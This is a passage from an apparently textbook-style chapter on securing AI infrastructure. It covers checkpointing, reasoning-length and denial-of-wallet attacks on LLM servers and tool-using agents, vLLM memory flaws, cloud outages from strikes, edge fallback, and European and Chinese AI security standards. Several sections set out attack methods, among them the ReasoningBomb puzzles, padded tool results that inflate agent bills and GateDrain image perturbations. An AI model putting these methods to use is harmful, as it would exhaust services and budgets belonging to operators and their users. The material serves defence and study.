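Smaller teams can recover in much the same way. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model on 60 machines with eight GPUs each. Hardware problems occurred almost every week. When a machine failed, the team replaced it with one of four spares and restarted the job from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training progress.

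### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after a failure. Let *C* be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, *M* the average time between failures and *T* the time between checkpoints. If training stops during each save, the share of time lost is roughly

*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The first part is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, since a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints and loses *T*/2. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives a result often known as Young's formula:

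*T* = √(2*CM*)

With one failure every 186 minutes, as in the Llama 3 run:

| Time to save | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 43 minutes | 23% |
| 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% |
| 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 4% |

If each restart takes five minutes, restarting adds a further loss of 2.7%. By this estimate, Meta could not have kept useful training above 90% if every save had stopped the cluster for a minute. Meta reports working to shorten both checkpointing and start-up.

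Each checkpoint contains the weights, so it needs the same protection against theft as the finished model. Some older checkpoints are also worth keeping, because the latest one will be damaged too if a faulty chip or an intruder has altered the weights without anyone noticing.

### Short requests that cause long computations

An attacker can stop a service without damaging hardware by overloading it. Overloading an ordinary website usually takes a flood of traffic, because each request for a stored page takes the server little work. A language model does more work the longer its answer is, and a short prompt can lead to a very long answer. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they write out intermediate steps before answering.

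In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short puzzles that make reasoning models generate long responses. Measuring the target model's full response to each candidate puzzle took 23 to 191 seconds, so they built a small program that predicted the response's length in about 0.2 milliseconds. Across ten models, the puzzles produced responses of 18,759 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as ordinary questions. Filters that checked the prompt and the start of the response caught only 1.6% of the attacks on one model, which isn't surprising because a hard puzzle is also a legitimate question.

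The researchers then simulated a server with eight GPUs on which one request in ten was hostile:

| Longest response allowed | Fall in ordinary requests served | Attackers' share of computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8,000 tokens | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16,000 tokens | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 49.8% | 64.3% |

A length limit clearly helps, but a low one also cuts off long answers that users need. The exact percentages matter less, because the simulated server handled one request at a time, whereas real servers process many together, and the test used only 100 ordinary questions and ten hostile prompts. The drop in ordinary throughput in the last row also looks too small. If attackers take 64% of the computing time, ordinary throughput should fall by about 64%, unless the ordinary questions in that run happened to be shorter.

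Long answers take up memory as well as time. For the 80-layer model described earlier, eight answers of 32,000 tokens need about 84 gigabytes of KV cache, more than an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) explains how this blocks other users of vLLM. The scheduler takes waiting requests strictly in order, so if the first doesn't fit in memory, even very short requests behind it must wait.

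Object detectors that process camera images have a similar weakness. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes around possible objects, then compares the boxes to remove duplicates. In a simple implementation, 1,000 boxes need up to about 500,000 comparisons, and 10,000 boxes need up to about 50 million. An attacker can alter the image, or put a printed pattern in front of the camera, so that the detector proposes thousands of boxes where there are no objects.

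Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, stress that a limit has to come before the computationally heavy step. Keeping only ten boxes after the comparisons protects later stages but does not reduce the number of comparisons. They describe TrackShield, which limits how many objects enter the tracking stage, which follows them from one video frame to the next. Under attack, a small on-board computer missed its 50-millisecond deadline on every frame without TrackShield and on 0.7% of frames with it. Tracking was still less accurate than normal, and nobody had tested the defence against attackers who adapt to it.

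A time limit works for any kind of input, but the user may get a partial answer or none. Telling a model to be brief shortens its answers on average but doesn't guarantee a maximum length, so it shouldn't be the only protection.

### The vLLM memory flaw of October 2026

Some requests exhaust a server before the model does any work. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes CVE-2026-116177, a flaw in the code that prepares images for the Nemotron-VL model. When this code started, it changed the limit on image pixels for the whole program, so anyone who could send the server a crafted image could make it run out of memory without logging in.

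The attack requires sending little data because image files are compressed. A picture of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels takes up 7.5 gigabytes in memory at three bytes per pixel, but if it is all one colour, the file can be smaller than 10 megabytes and would pass a limit on upload size.

The flaw affects vLLM versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x and has a severity score of 7.5. A server that never loads the Nemotron-VL code is probably safe. Ferris wrote on 26 October that vLLM had fixed the flaw that week, in version 0.25.0. The fix is probably older, since a vulnerability record from August mentions version 0.26.0. If so, operators who had installed the summer's updates were protected before the flaw became public. Operators who can't update should require a login and restrict who may send pictures.

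Resource exhaustion was also the most common pattern in the study of AI infrastructure flaws by Dong and colleagues. Three other vLLM flaws from 2026 show how easily a limit can miss its target:

- One request could carry an unlimited list of prompts, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute. A customer with a valid key could exhaust the server while staying within a limit on the number of requests.
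- vLLM had a 25-megabyte limit on audio files but read the whole file into memory before checking it, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) describes.
- In Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234*, a particular combination of requests makes the server produce a token number that doesn't exist. This crashes the worker process and stops the service for every customer until someone restarts it.

After a crash, a server needs almost three minutes to reload 810 gigabytes of model weights at 5 gigabytes a second, so an attacker could keep it down by sending one crafted request every few minutes. The operator therefore has to block the request that caused the crash, in addition to setting up automatic restarts.

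### Bills run up through an agent's tools

A service that rents its model from a cloud provider may not slow down under attack, because the provider has plenty of capacity. Instead, the service's bill rises, which is called denial of wallet.

AI agents make this worse by paying for the same text repeatedly. When an agent uses a tool, such as a document search, it usually adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for the next step. If the original prompt has *P* tokens and each tool result has *R*, then *N* calls to the model process

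*NP* + *N*(*N* − 1)*R*/2

input tokens. With 20 calls and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, results of 200 tokens lead to a total of 58,000. An attacker who controls the search service and pads each result to 5,000 tokens raises this to 970,000.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on six families of models in *Persistent Billable State*. The attacker controlled only the tool's results, which also encouraged the agent to keep using the tool. In the most extreme session, the model processed 14,293 times as many input tokens as in its first call. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with at most $0.025 for a harmless session. Such losses could add up to a great deal for an operator whose agent runs thousands of sessions a day.

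The researchers then set four limits, which the program running the agent checks before each new call: the size of the prompt, how fast it grows, the number of further steps, and total spending. Together, these limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks that were replayed. In a separate live test, they blocked all ten attacks and let all 20 ordinary four-step tasks finish. Longer tasks could reach the limits more often, and replayed attacks can't adapt to a defence.

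Few projects have such limits. Zhang and colleagues found that, of 95 public projects for connecting agents to tools, 17 had at least one kind of safeguard and only one had a limit on cost.

Deleting old tool results would save money, but agents often need them. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in two of 12 cases after deletion, compared with ten or 11 when the program compressed the results instead. A spending limit prevents a large bill, but an attacker can stop the agent by using up the budget. Separate budgets for each user and task keep such an outage small.

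### Failures that affect many machines at once

Limits on requests don't help when machines fail together because they depend on the same thing:

| Shared dependency | What stops | A fallback that could keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | The servers and stored data in one area | A second region with its own copy of the model |
| Identity service | New logins, then running programs as their credentials expire | Local accounts, or credentials that last longer |
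| Power supply | Every machine on it | Batteries and generators, or another site |
| Buildings | Machines and data, perhaps permanently | Copies far away |

A failure in the identity system can be confusing because the model servers are healthy but reject every request. Longer-lasting credentials would let the servers keep accepting requests during the failure, but a thief could also use stolen credentials for longer.

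AI training can itself strain the power supply. During the Llama 3 run, tens of thousands of GPUs sometimes paused or restarted together, for example while waiting for a checkpoint. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that this could instantly change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts.

The war on Iran caused a much more serious failure. Cloud providers divide a region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres, so that customers can survive the loss of one. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The consequences unfolded as follows:

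1. The strikes damaged two data centres in the UAE as well as facilities in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).
2. In Bahrain, the damage affected several zones, which effectively took the whole region offline. In the UAE, AWS could not recover one zone out of three, as Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports.
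3. Customers had to move their work to other regions (Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) describes the disruption).
4. On 15 September, about six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in the lost UAE zone.

Any AI model hosted only in the lost facilities would have stopped running. A customer who used a public model could have downloaded it again elsewhere, but one who had trained a model on private data and kept every copy in those facilities could have lost it permanently. Availability measured as a percentage of time doesn't account for permanent loss.

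CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points to the limits of spreading data across zones. Separate zones protect well against a fire or a failed transformer, but a war can hit several in one month. Multiplying the zones' failure rates, as in the calculation for independent fallbacks, would have badly underestimated the risk. The weights and any irreplaceable training data need at least one copy in another region, and the operator should practise starting the service from that copy.

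### Falling back to a smaller model

If the cloud is unreachable, a service may be able to continue on an edge server or the user's device. The nurse's phone could still answer simple questions with its built-in model. But that model will make more mistakes on difficult questions, because it has a few billion weights, compared with hundreds of billions for a large cloud model.

Some systems decide for each request whether to send it to the cloud, which gives attackers another way to cause an overload. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) studied a small image-recognition model that sends a picture to the cloud when the scores of its two best guesses are too close. By slightly changing the pixels, they raised the share of pictures sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9% without sending any more requests.

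In their test, users sent 50 pictures a second and the cloud could handle about 36.5. Normally only 23 reach it. If half the pictures come from an attacker, the cloud receives

25 × 0.46 + 25 × 1 = 36.5

and has no spare capacity. Waiting times rise steeply near this point, and the slowest 1% of ordinary requests took more than ten times as long as before.

The proposed defence limits how many pictures each sender can pass to the cloud and gives priority to users who have logged in. When the cloud rejects a picture, the device uses the answer it already has. An attacker with many identities can get around the per-sender limit, so the researchers also tested a combined limit on everyone who hadn't logged in. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the time within which 99% of ordinary requests finished fell from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the system rejected 52.1% of legitimate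 requests from users who hadn't logged in, up from 2.8%. Overall accuracy for ordinary users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%, which means about 40% more wrong answers.

Switching from a cloud model to a fallback model on the phone also changes who can attack the system. An eavesdropper on the network has nothing to record because requests stay on the phone, but an attacker may have copied the phone's model and prepared inputs that fool it. If the cloud model normally detects such inputs, the attacker could first jam the connection to force the switch. The fallback model therefore needs the same security tests as the main one, even if people rarely use it.

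Some tasks should stop instead. An assistant that can summarise notes offline might refuse to calculate a drug dose until the cloud model is back. Other tasks, such as keeping a drone in the air, can't safely stop. For these, a false tamper alarm that shuts down the device would remove the last fallback.

The device also has to work without the cloud's login service. It can accept a login it has checked recently, but then the hospital can't immediately block a stolen phone during an outage. A reasonable compromise is a time limit on offline use that is longer than the outages the hospital expects.

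## Combining AI-specific and conventional requirements

The hospital's fallback plan needs both conventional and AI-specific requirements. A time limit on offline logins is conventional, because it would make sense for any system on a phone. Security tests for the smaller model are AI-specific, because only a system that contains a model needs them. In 2019, TC260 recommended combining the two kinds. It grouped the conventional requirements as service-interface security, software and hardware security, and service availability. It wanted the same combination for open-source frameworks.

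China already had standards for cloud computing, big data and personal information, but few that dealt directly with AI security. TC260 wanted the new AI security standards to be fully compatible with the existing ones, so that companies would not have to follow two conflicting sets of rules.

### Is AI security a branch of cybersecurity?

One view is that AI security is cybersecurity with some additions. TC260 wrote that "AI security is still a part of cybersecurity". *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, also treats it as a subset of cybersecurity. On this view, a company should extend its existing rules on access, updates and suppliers to cover weights and training data. Many incidents in earlier sections support this. For example, the Verkada attackers used administrator credentials from an exposed server,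 and the ShadowMQ flaws came from accepting unauthenticated messages.

The other position holds that models need requirements of their own. Conventional security assumes that someone can find and repair faulty code, but a model's behaviour comes from its weights, where there may be no single fault to repair. An attacker can also make a model give a wrong answer without breaking any access rule, for example by showing a camera a printed pattern. Patching the server and using strong passwords would not prevent this. ETSI itself justifies a special focus on AI partly by citing poisoned training data and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads.

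The clearest example of this second approach is *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard (prEN 18282) from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It covers only AI-specific security and leaves conventional requirements to other documents, but it states that those requirements still apply.

Part of the disagreement is about what "security" means. TC260's list of security attributes includes fairness and transparency, which passwords and patches can't provide. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, separates the "narrow sense" of AI cybersecurity from the broader question of whether a system is trustworthy. The first position is much stronger when security is meant in the narrow sense, especially for infrastructure, which is mostly ordinary computers.

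### What developers report

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) provides a way to test the two positions. The researchers collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and from GitHub projects linked to its models. Searching for words such as "vulnerability" found only about 1% of them, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise security discussions that didn't use those words. This produced a collection of 312,868 discussions.

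They then read a sample of 753 posts and labelled the problems and proposed solutions in each. A post could have several labels.

| Theme | Examples | Issues | Share of issues | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | Incompatible parts, code execution, exposed servers | 945 | 62% | 369 |
| External tools and ecosystem | Outdated packages, excessive permissions | 339 | 22% | 289 |
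| Model | Prompt injection, unsafe output | 164 | 11% | 33 |
| Data | Leaked or poisoned data | 77 | 5% | 6 |

The first two themes account for 84% of the issues in these discussions, which supports the view that AI security is mostly cybersecurity. They have about one solution for every two issues, whereas the model and data themes have about one for every six, so developers seem to have much less idea what to do about problems with models and data. Nguyen and colleagues found that people often worked around a model's weakness, for instance by rewording its prompt, without changing the model.

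A conventional software fix can solve a problem with a model, so AI-specific and conventional requirements don't match one to one. For example, one TensorFlow discussion covered how an attacker could manipulate an image so that it deceived the model after resizing. The proposed fix was stricter input checking in the software.

The shares depend on which issues count as security problems and which count as AI-specific. The largest group of software issues, with 325 labels, concerns incompatible files, frameworks or hardware. It includes crashes caused by an unrecognised file type, which many people would call a bug rather than a security problem. Without this group, the share of model and data issues rises from 16% to 20%. The researchers also class unsafe deserialization, with 85 labels, as a software issue, but it could equally count as AI-specific, since it matters here largely because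 people share models as pickle files. Making both changes would raise the share to 27%, still far below half.

The sample also overrepresents Hugging Face, which supplied about half of the posts the researchers read but less than 3% of the security discussions they found. A proportional sample would include more posts from GitHub, where projects consist mainly of code, and so would probably contain even more conventional issues. More seriously, developers can only discuss what they notice. A crash is obvious, but a stolen or subtly poisoned model may go unnoticed for years. The study is therefore better evidence of developers' daily work than of how much damage each kind of attack does.

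The evidence supports starting with conventional security, where most of the reported problems are and where solutions exist, but not relying on it alone. A company that simply hands AI to its existing security team may find that nobody on the team knows how to test a model.

### Principle 6 of ETSI's standard

ETSI issued its requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European Standard in December. Both versions have 13 principles, from design to disposal. Principle 6, "Secure the infrastructure", has the same wording in both. In the European Standard, ETSI (2025) divides it into six provisions, where "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation:

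| Provision | What it asks for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.2-1 | Developers and operators shall review access to "APIs, models, data, and training and processing pipelines" | Conventional, extended to AI assets |
| 5.2.2-2 | Developers who offer an interface to outsiders shall control attacks through it, for example with "limits on model access rate" | AI-specific |
| 5.2.2-3 | Non-public training data "shall only be present in the training and development environments" | Both |
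| 5.2.2-4 | Developers and operators shall publish a "vulnerability disclosure policy" | Conventional |
| 5.2.2-5 | They shall "create, test and maintain" plans for incidents and recovery | Conventional |
| 5.2.2-6 | They should ensure that cloud contracts "support compliance with the above requirements" | Conventional |

An interface (API) lets programs send requests to each other. The limit in the second provision makes it harder for an outsider to copy a model by collecting its answers, or to poison it by quickly feeding it false examples. The other provisions mostly apply familiar rules to new assets, much as TC260 recommended.

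The provisions are broad, which makes them useful to many organisations but hard to fail. Under the first, a company should "identify appropriate measures" for access, but it doesn't have to put a password on every management function, the precaution that NEAR AI had neglected. A careful reviewer would have noticed the missing password, but someone could have reviewed the access rules carelessly and still believed that the proxy was enough.

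Principle 6 also covers only part of TC260's conventional list. It addresses interfaces but doesn't mention hardware, and it addresses availability mainly through the recovery plan. The April version named 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security. In the September draft of the European Standard, ETSI moved all 21 to a list of background reading that companies don't need for conformity. This gives companies more freedom but leaves fewer conventional requirements.

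### Computing platforms and the draft for the AI Act

ETSI's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023) fills much of the hardware gap. It covers the hardware and basic software of AI servers in data centres and at the edge. It starts with conventional capabilities, such as access control, integrity checks, auditing and recovery. It adds functions for AI, including isolation of accelerators, encryption of models, protection of AI-related logs, recovery of interrupted training and detection of attacks on inference.

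The framework lists 16 threats to the platform itself, including misuse of a USB or debug port, a stolen disk, and an attack from one customer's virtual machine on another's. Another is tampering with the system clock, which makes the logs unreliable and can hide an intruder's actions. ETSI describes the threat to models and data as "indirect" for nine of the 16, because the attacker first gains access or control and can then attack the model. This is a good argument for conventional requirements even if the owner cares only about the model.

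A separate list covers the models and datasets on the platform. For example, an attacker may recover a deleted model from a disk that the owner didn't erase properly. Ordinary rules for disposing of disks would prevent this, but only if people apply them to old model files as carefully as to old customer records.

CEN-CENELEC organise their draft around five kinds of threat: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), inputs that fool a model, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each, a company should consider measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. The draft has separate requirements for testing, including tests by a "red team" that plays the attacker.

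The draft is much more detailed than principle 6 on how to protect a model, but conventional requirements are "outside the scope of this document", so it works well only alongside a conventional standard. A company that used it as a complete checklist could test its model thoroughly and still leave a management port open to the internet. The draft does advise including AI in a company's ordinary security management, but this advice is in an informative annex, so it is guidance and not a requirement.

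### Which of these documents are binding?

| Document | Type | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| TC260's white paper, 2019 | Recommendations for future standards | None |
| ETSI's computing-platform framework, 2023 | Group report | None |
| ETSI's baseline requirements, April 2025 | Technical specification | Voluntary |
| ETSI's baseline requirements, December 2025 | European Standard | Voluntary |
| CEN-CENELEC's draft, May 2026 | Draft for comment | None |
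| EU AI Act | Law | Binding on those it covers, in stages |

The word "shall" in a standard marks what an organisation must do to claim that it meets the standard, but it doesn't create a legal duty. National adoption doesn't change this. Slovenia published ETSI's European Standard as a national standard in January 2026, and the standard has been valid in Estonia since the end of 2025. The Estonian catalogue entry doesn't link it to any directive or regulation.

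CEN-CENELEC's draft is more closely tied to the law, because it is meant to help companies meet Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but the European Commission normally has to recognise the standard as harmonised first. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the enquiry began on 7 May and marks the draft "Not Harmonized". The German consultation on DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) ran until 15 July. The draft carries a warning that it may change and should not be referred to as a European Standard.

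A contract can make a voluntary standard binding on the companies that sign it. A hospital could require its cloud provider to follow ETSI's standard and to show the test results. This may be unrealistic for a small customer of a large provider, because the provider usually writes the contract.

### A factory inspection system

Suppose a factory makes brakes from metal castings bought from several suppliers. Cameras photograph each casting, and a small model in each camera checks the pictures for cracks. If the model has low confidence in a result, the camera sends the picture to a larger model on the factory's own server. The hardest cases go to a model in the cloud, which suppliers can also use to check their own castings. Human inspectors view the flagged pictures on tablets and correct the models' mistakes, and the factory uses these corrections in the next round of training.

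Each part of this system needs conventional protection for its interfaces, hardware and availability, and at least one AI-specific addition:

| Part | Interface | Hardware | Availability | AI-specific addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | A personal login for each inspector | Encrypted storage | Inspectors can work offline | A second person checks a sample of corrections before training |
| Cameras | A different password for each camera | Debug port off, signed firmware | Spare cameras | Tests with cracked castings that someone has tried to disguise |
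| On-site server | A login for management functions | A locked room | A second server | Models only in formats that contain no code |
| Cloud model | Narrow permissions for each key | Separation from other customers | The on-site model takes over | A limit on how many answers each supplier can collect |
| Links | Encryption, with identity checks at both ends | Unused network sockets off | A second connection | Messages of equal size at fixed intervals |

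An attack can succeed if either kind is missing:

| Part | Attack if a conventional requirement is missing | Attack if the AI-specific addition is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tablets | A thief uses a stolen tablet to approve cracked castings | A dishonest inspector labels cracked castings as sound, and the next model learns to pass them |
| Cameras | An intruder with a shared password changes every camera's settings | A supplier paints a mark next to a crack, and the model misses it |
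| On-site server | Someone on the factory network runs a program through an open management port | An engineer loads a downloaded model, which runs an attacker's code |
| Cloud model | Someone with a stolen key uses up the factory's budget | A supplier trains an imitation of the model and uses it to find defects that pass |
| Links | An intruder replaces a picture of a cracked casting with one of a sound casting | A competitor counts the encrypted uploads and estimates how many castings look doubtful |

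Most of the attackers in the last column don't have to break into anything. The inspector and the supplier with an account have valid logins, painting the mark requires no login, and the competitor only watches traffic, so better passwords would not stop any of them. The downloaded model, however, gives an outsider a way past the factory's conventional defences.

The AI-specific requirements also depend on the conventional ones. Someone who controls the on-site server can replace the model after testing, delete the test results or raise a supplier's limit. The factory should therefore secure the server first, then test the model before using it for real inspections.

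Some additions may not be worth making. Suppose the cameras photograph two castings a second, one in 20 needs the cloud model, and each picture is 5 megabytes. Sending only those pictures takes 4 megabits a second on average. Sending a message of the same size for every casting would hide the number of doubtful ones but take 80 megabits a second. Sending one such message every five seconds, with filler when no picture is waiting, would also hide the number and take only 8 megabits a second, but it would delay the answer by a few seconds. If competitors could learn little from the number of doubtful castings, the factory might reasonably do neither.

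### When requirements conflict

The hardest conflict is between installing a security update quickly and retesting the model first. Attackers tried to exploit a vulnerability in LMDeploy less than 13 hours after the main disclosure. But ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update "as though a new version of a model has been developed" and repeat the security tests. Skipping the tests is risky because updates sometimes break things. Nguyen and colleagues found incompatibility problems in 35% of the posts they read.

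The delay can be short if the factory prepares its tests in advance. Suppose it wants to be fairly sure that the model misses no more than one cracked casting in 1,000. If the true share of misses is *p*, the chance that the model catches all *n* cracked castings in a test is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*pn*)

This falls to about 5% when *pn* = 3, so the factory needs

*n* = 3/*p* = 3/0.001 = 3,000 pictures

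If the model catches the cracks in all 3,000 stored pictures, its miss rate is unlikely to be above one in 1,000. The test takes ten minutes at five pictures a second. Stored pictures can't show how the model would handle new lighting or a new kind of crack, so the factory still needs occasional slower tests, but it can repair a dangerous flaw before finishing them.

How much testing an update needs also depends on its type. A fix to a login page shouldn't change the model's answers, so it is enough to confirm that the old and new versions give the same answers on the stored pictures. A new accelerator driver or framework version can change how the machine rounds numbers, so it should get the full test. If testing takes longer than expected, the factory can block outside access to the old server or inspect castings by hand until the update is ready.

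Encryption conflicts with speed much less here than inside a large cluster. At 5 gigabytes a second, encrypting one picture takes a millisecond, and the cameras have half a second for each casting, so the factory has no good reason to leave these links unencrypted. Confidential computing is a harder choice because it can slow the model considerably. The factory should use it only if it needs to hide its pictures from the cloud provider.

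Security requirements can also conflict. ETSI's rule that non-public training data may be present only in training and development environments helps prevent leaks. Read literally, it could forbid a backup in another region, which the factory may need after a fire. The sensible solution is to treat the backup as part of the training environment and protect it equally well. ETSI also requires operators to log system and user actions, which helps investigators after an attack, but detailed logs can expose prompts and keys. The factory could record who sent a request and when without keeping every picture and password.

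A limit on requests can reduce availability. If the factory speeds up production, its own cameras may reach a limit meant to stop suppliers from copying the model. Separate limits for the cameras and for each supplier would avoid this.

### Who is responsible?

ETSI assigns most duties to developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who run it in their infrastructure. Data custodians control data permissions and integrity. One organisation can have several roles. The factory is a system operator, but it also becomes a developer when it retrains a model on its inspectors' corrections. ETSI notes that an operator who changes a system can also become a "provider" under the EU AI Act, so retraining may bring new legal duties.

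Responsibility for preventing harm is often different from the ability to repair its cause:

| Problem | Who can repair the cause | What the factory can do |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in an open-source inference server | The framework's maintainers | Install the fix, or close the port until there is one |
| Weak separation between cloud customers | The cloud provider | Ask for evidence, or keep sensitive work on its own server |
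| A cloud model that misses more cracks after an update | The model's developer | Notice the change and return to the on-site model |
| A former inspector's account that still works | The factory | Close the account |

Maintainers of open-source frameworks don't fit these roles well. ETSI's definition of a developer includes people who work on open-source models, but someone who maintains a message library or an inference server may not create or adapt any AI model or system. Volunteer maintainers usually have no contract with the companies that use their code. ETSI instead requires developers and operators to assess the risks of any outside component they choose. An operator who uses a poorly documented or poorly secured component must be able to justify the decision in writing.

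This division is fair for risks that the maintainers disclose, as llama.cpp's do. It is much less fair when the software doesn't behave as documented, as happened with vLLM's handling of private addresses, because an operator can't reasonably check every line of a framework. Maintainers should at least provide safe defaults and a private way to report flaws. Companies that earn money from the framework should help pay for this work.

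The NEAR AI intrusion shows how responsibility can overlap. It depended on a dangerous function in SGLang, a missing password and a bug in NEAR AI's own proxy, and fixing any one of these would probably have stopped it. NEAR AI bears most of the responsibility because only it could have fixed two of the three and seen how they combined, but the design of the SGLang function was still at fault.

With a hosted model, the operator also depends on the developer for information. ETSI requires operators to tell users before updating a model, but it only recommends, with a "should", that developers help operators evaluate a changed model, for instance through a preview or a choice of versions. The factory's contract should therefore require advance notice and let the factory keep using the old version until it has tested the new one. The contract should also name a person at each company who will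 answer urgent calls at night.

### Does compliance reduce incidents?

There is no good evidence yet that organisations following these documents suffer fewer incidents. ETSI's European Standard is only a year old, and the CEN-CENELEC text is a draft. A companion document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on checking a system against ETSI's standard. A successful check would show that the organisation met the standard, but not that meeting it prevented an attack.

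Past incidents give indirect support. A serious access review would probably have found Verkada's exposed server and NEAR AI's missing password, and a tested recovery plan could have saved data that AWS customers lost in the UAE. But matching a requirement to an incident is easy in hindsight, and these cases leave out organisations that met the same requirement and were attacked anyway. The LiteLLM compromise is a reason for caution, because the attackers appear to have entered through a security scanner, a tool that compliant companies often use.

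Companies can also comply with written rules on paper without making their systems secure. CEN-CENELEC would let a company substitute another measure for one that isn't reasonably attainable, if it justifies the change in its technical documentation. This flexibility is necessary while methods for protecting models are immature. But an inspector can check a document more easily than a model, and may accept a weak defence because the justification is convincing.

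A proper comparison would need many organisations. Suppose 5% of similar companies have a serious incident each year, and compliance would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to follow about 900 companies in each group for a year. They would also have to account for careful companies being more likely to adopt a standard.

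Counting reported incidents could make compliance look harmful. A company that starts logging user actions will discover attacks it would previously have missed, so its count may rise while its security improves. Researchers could avoid some of this distortion by testing companies directly. They could count the known flaws still open after a week, check whether a harmless test model with hidden code gets past the company's defenses, and measure how long it takes to restore a service from backup.
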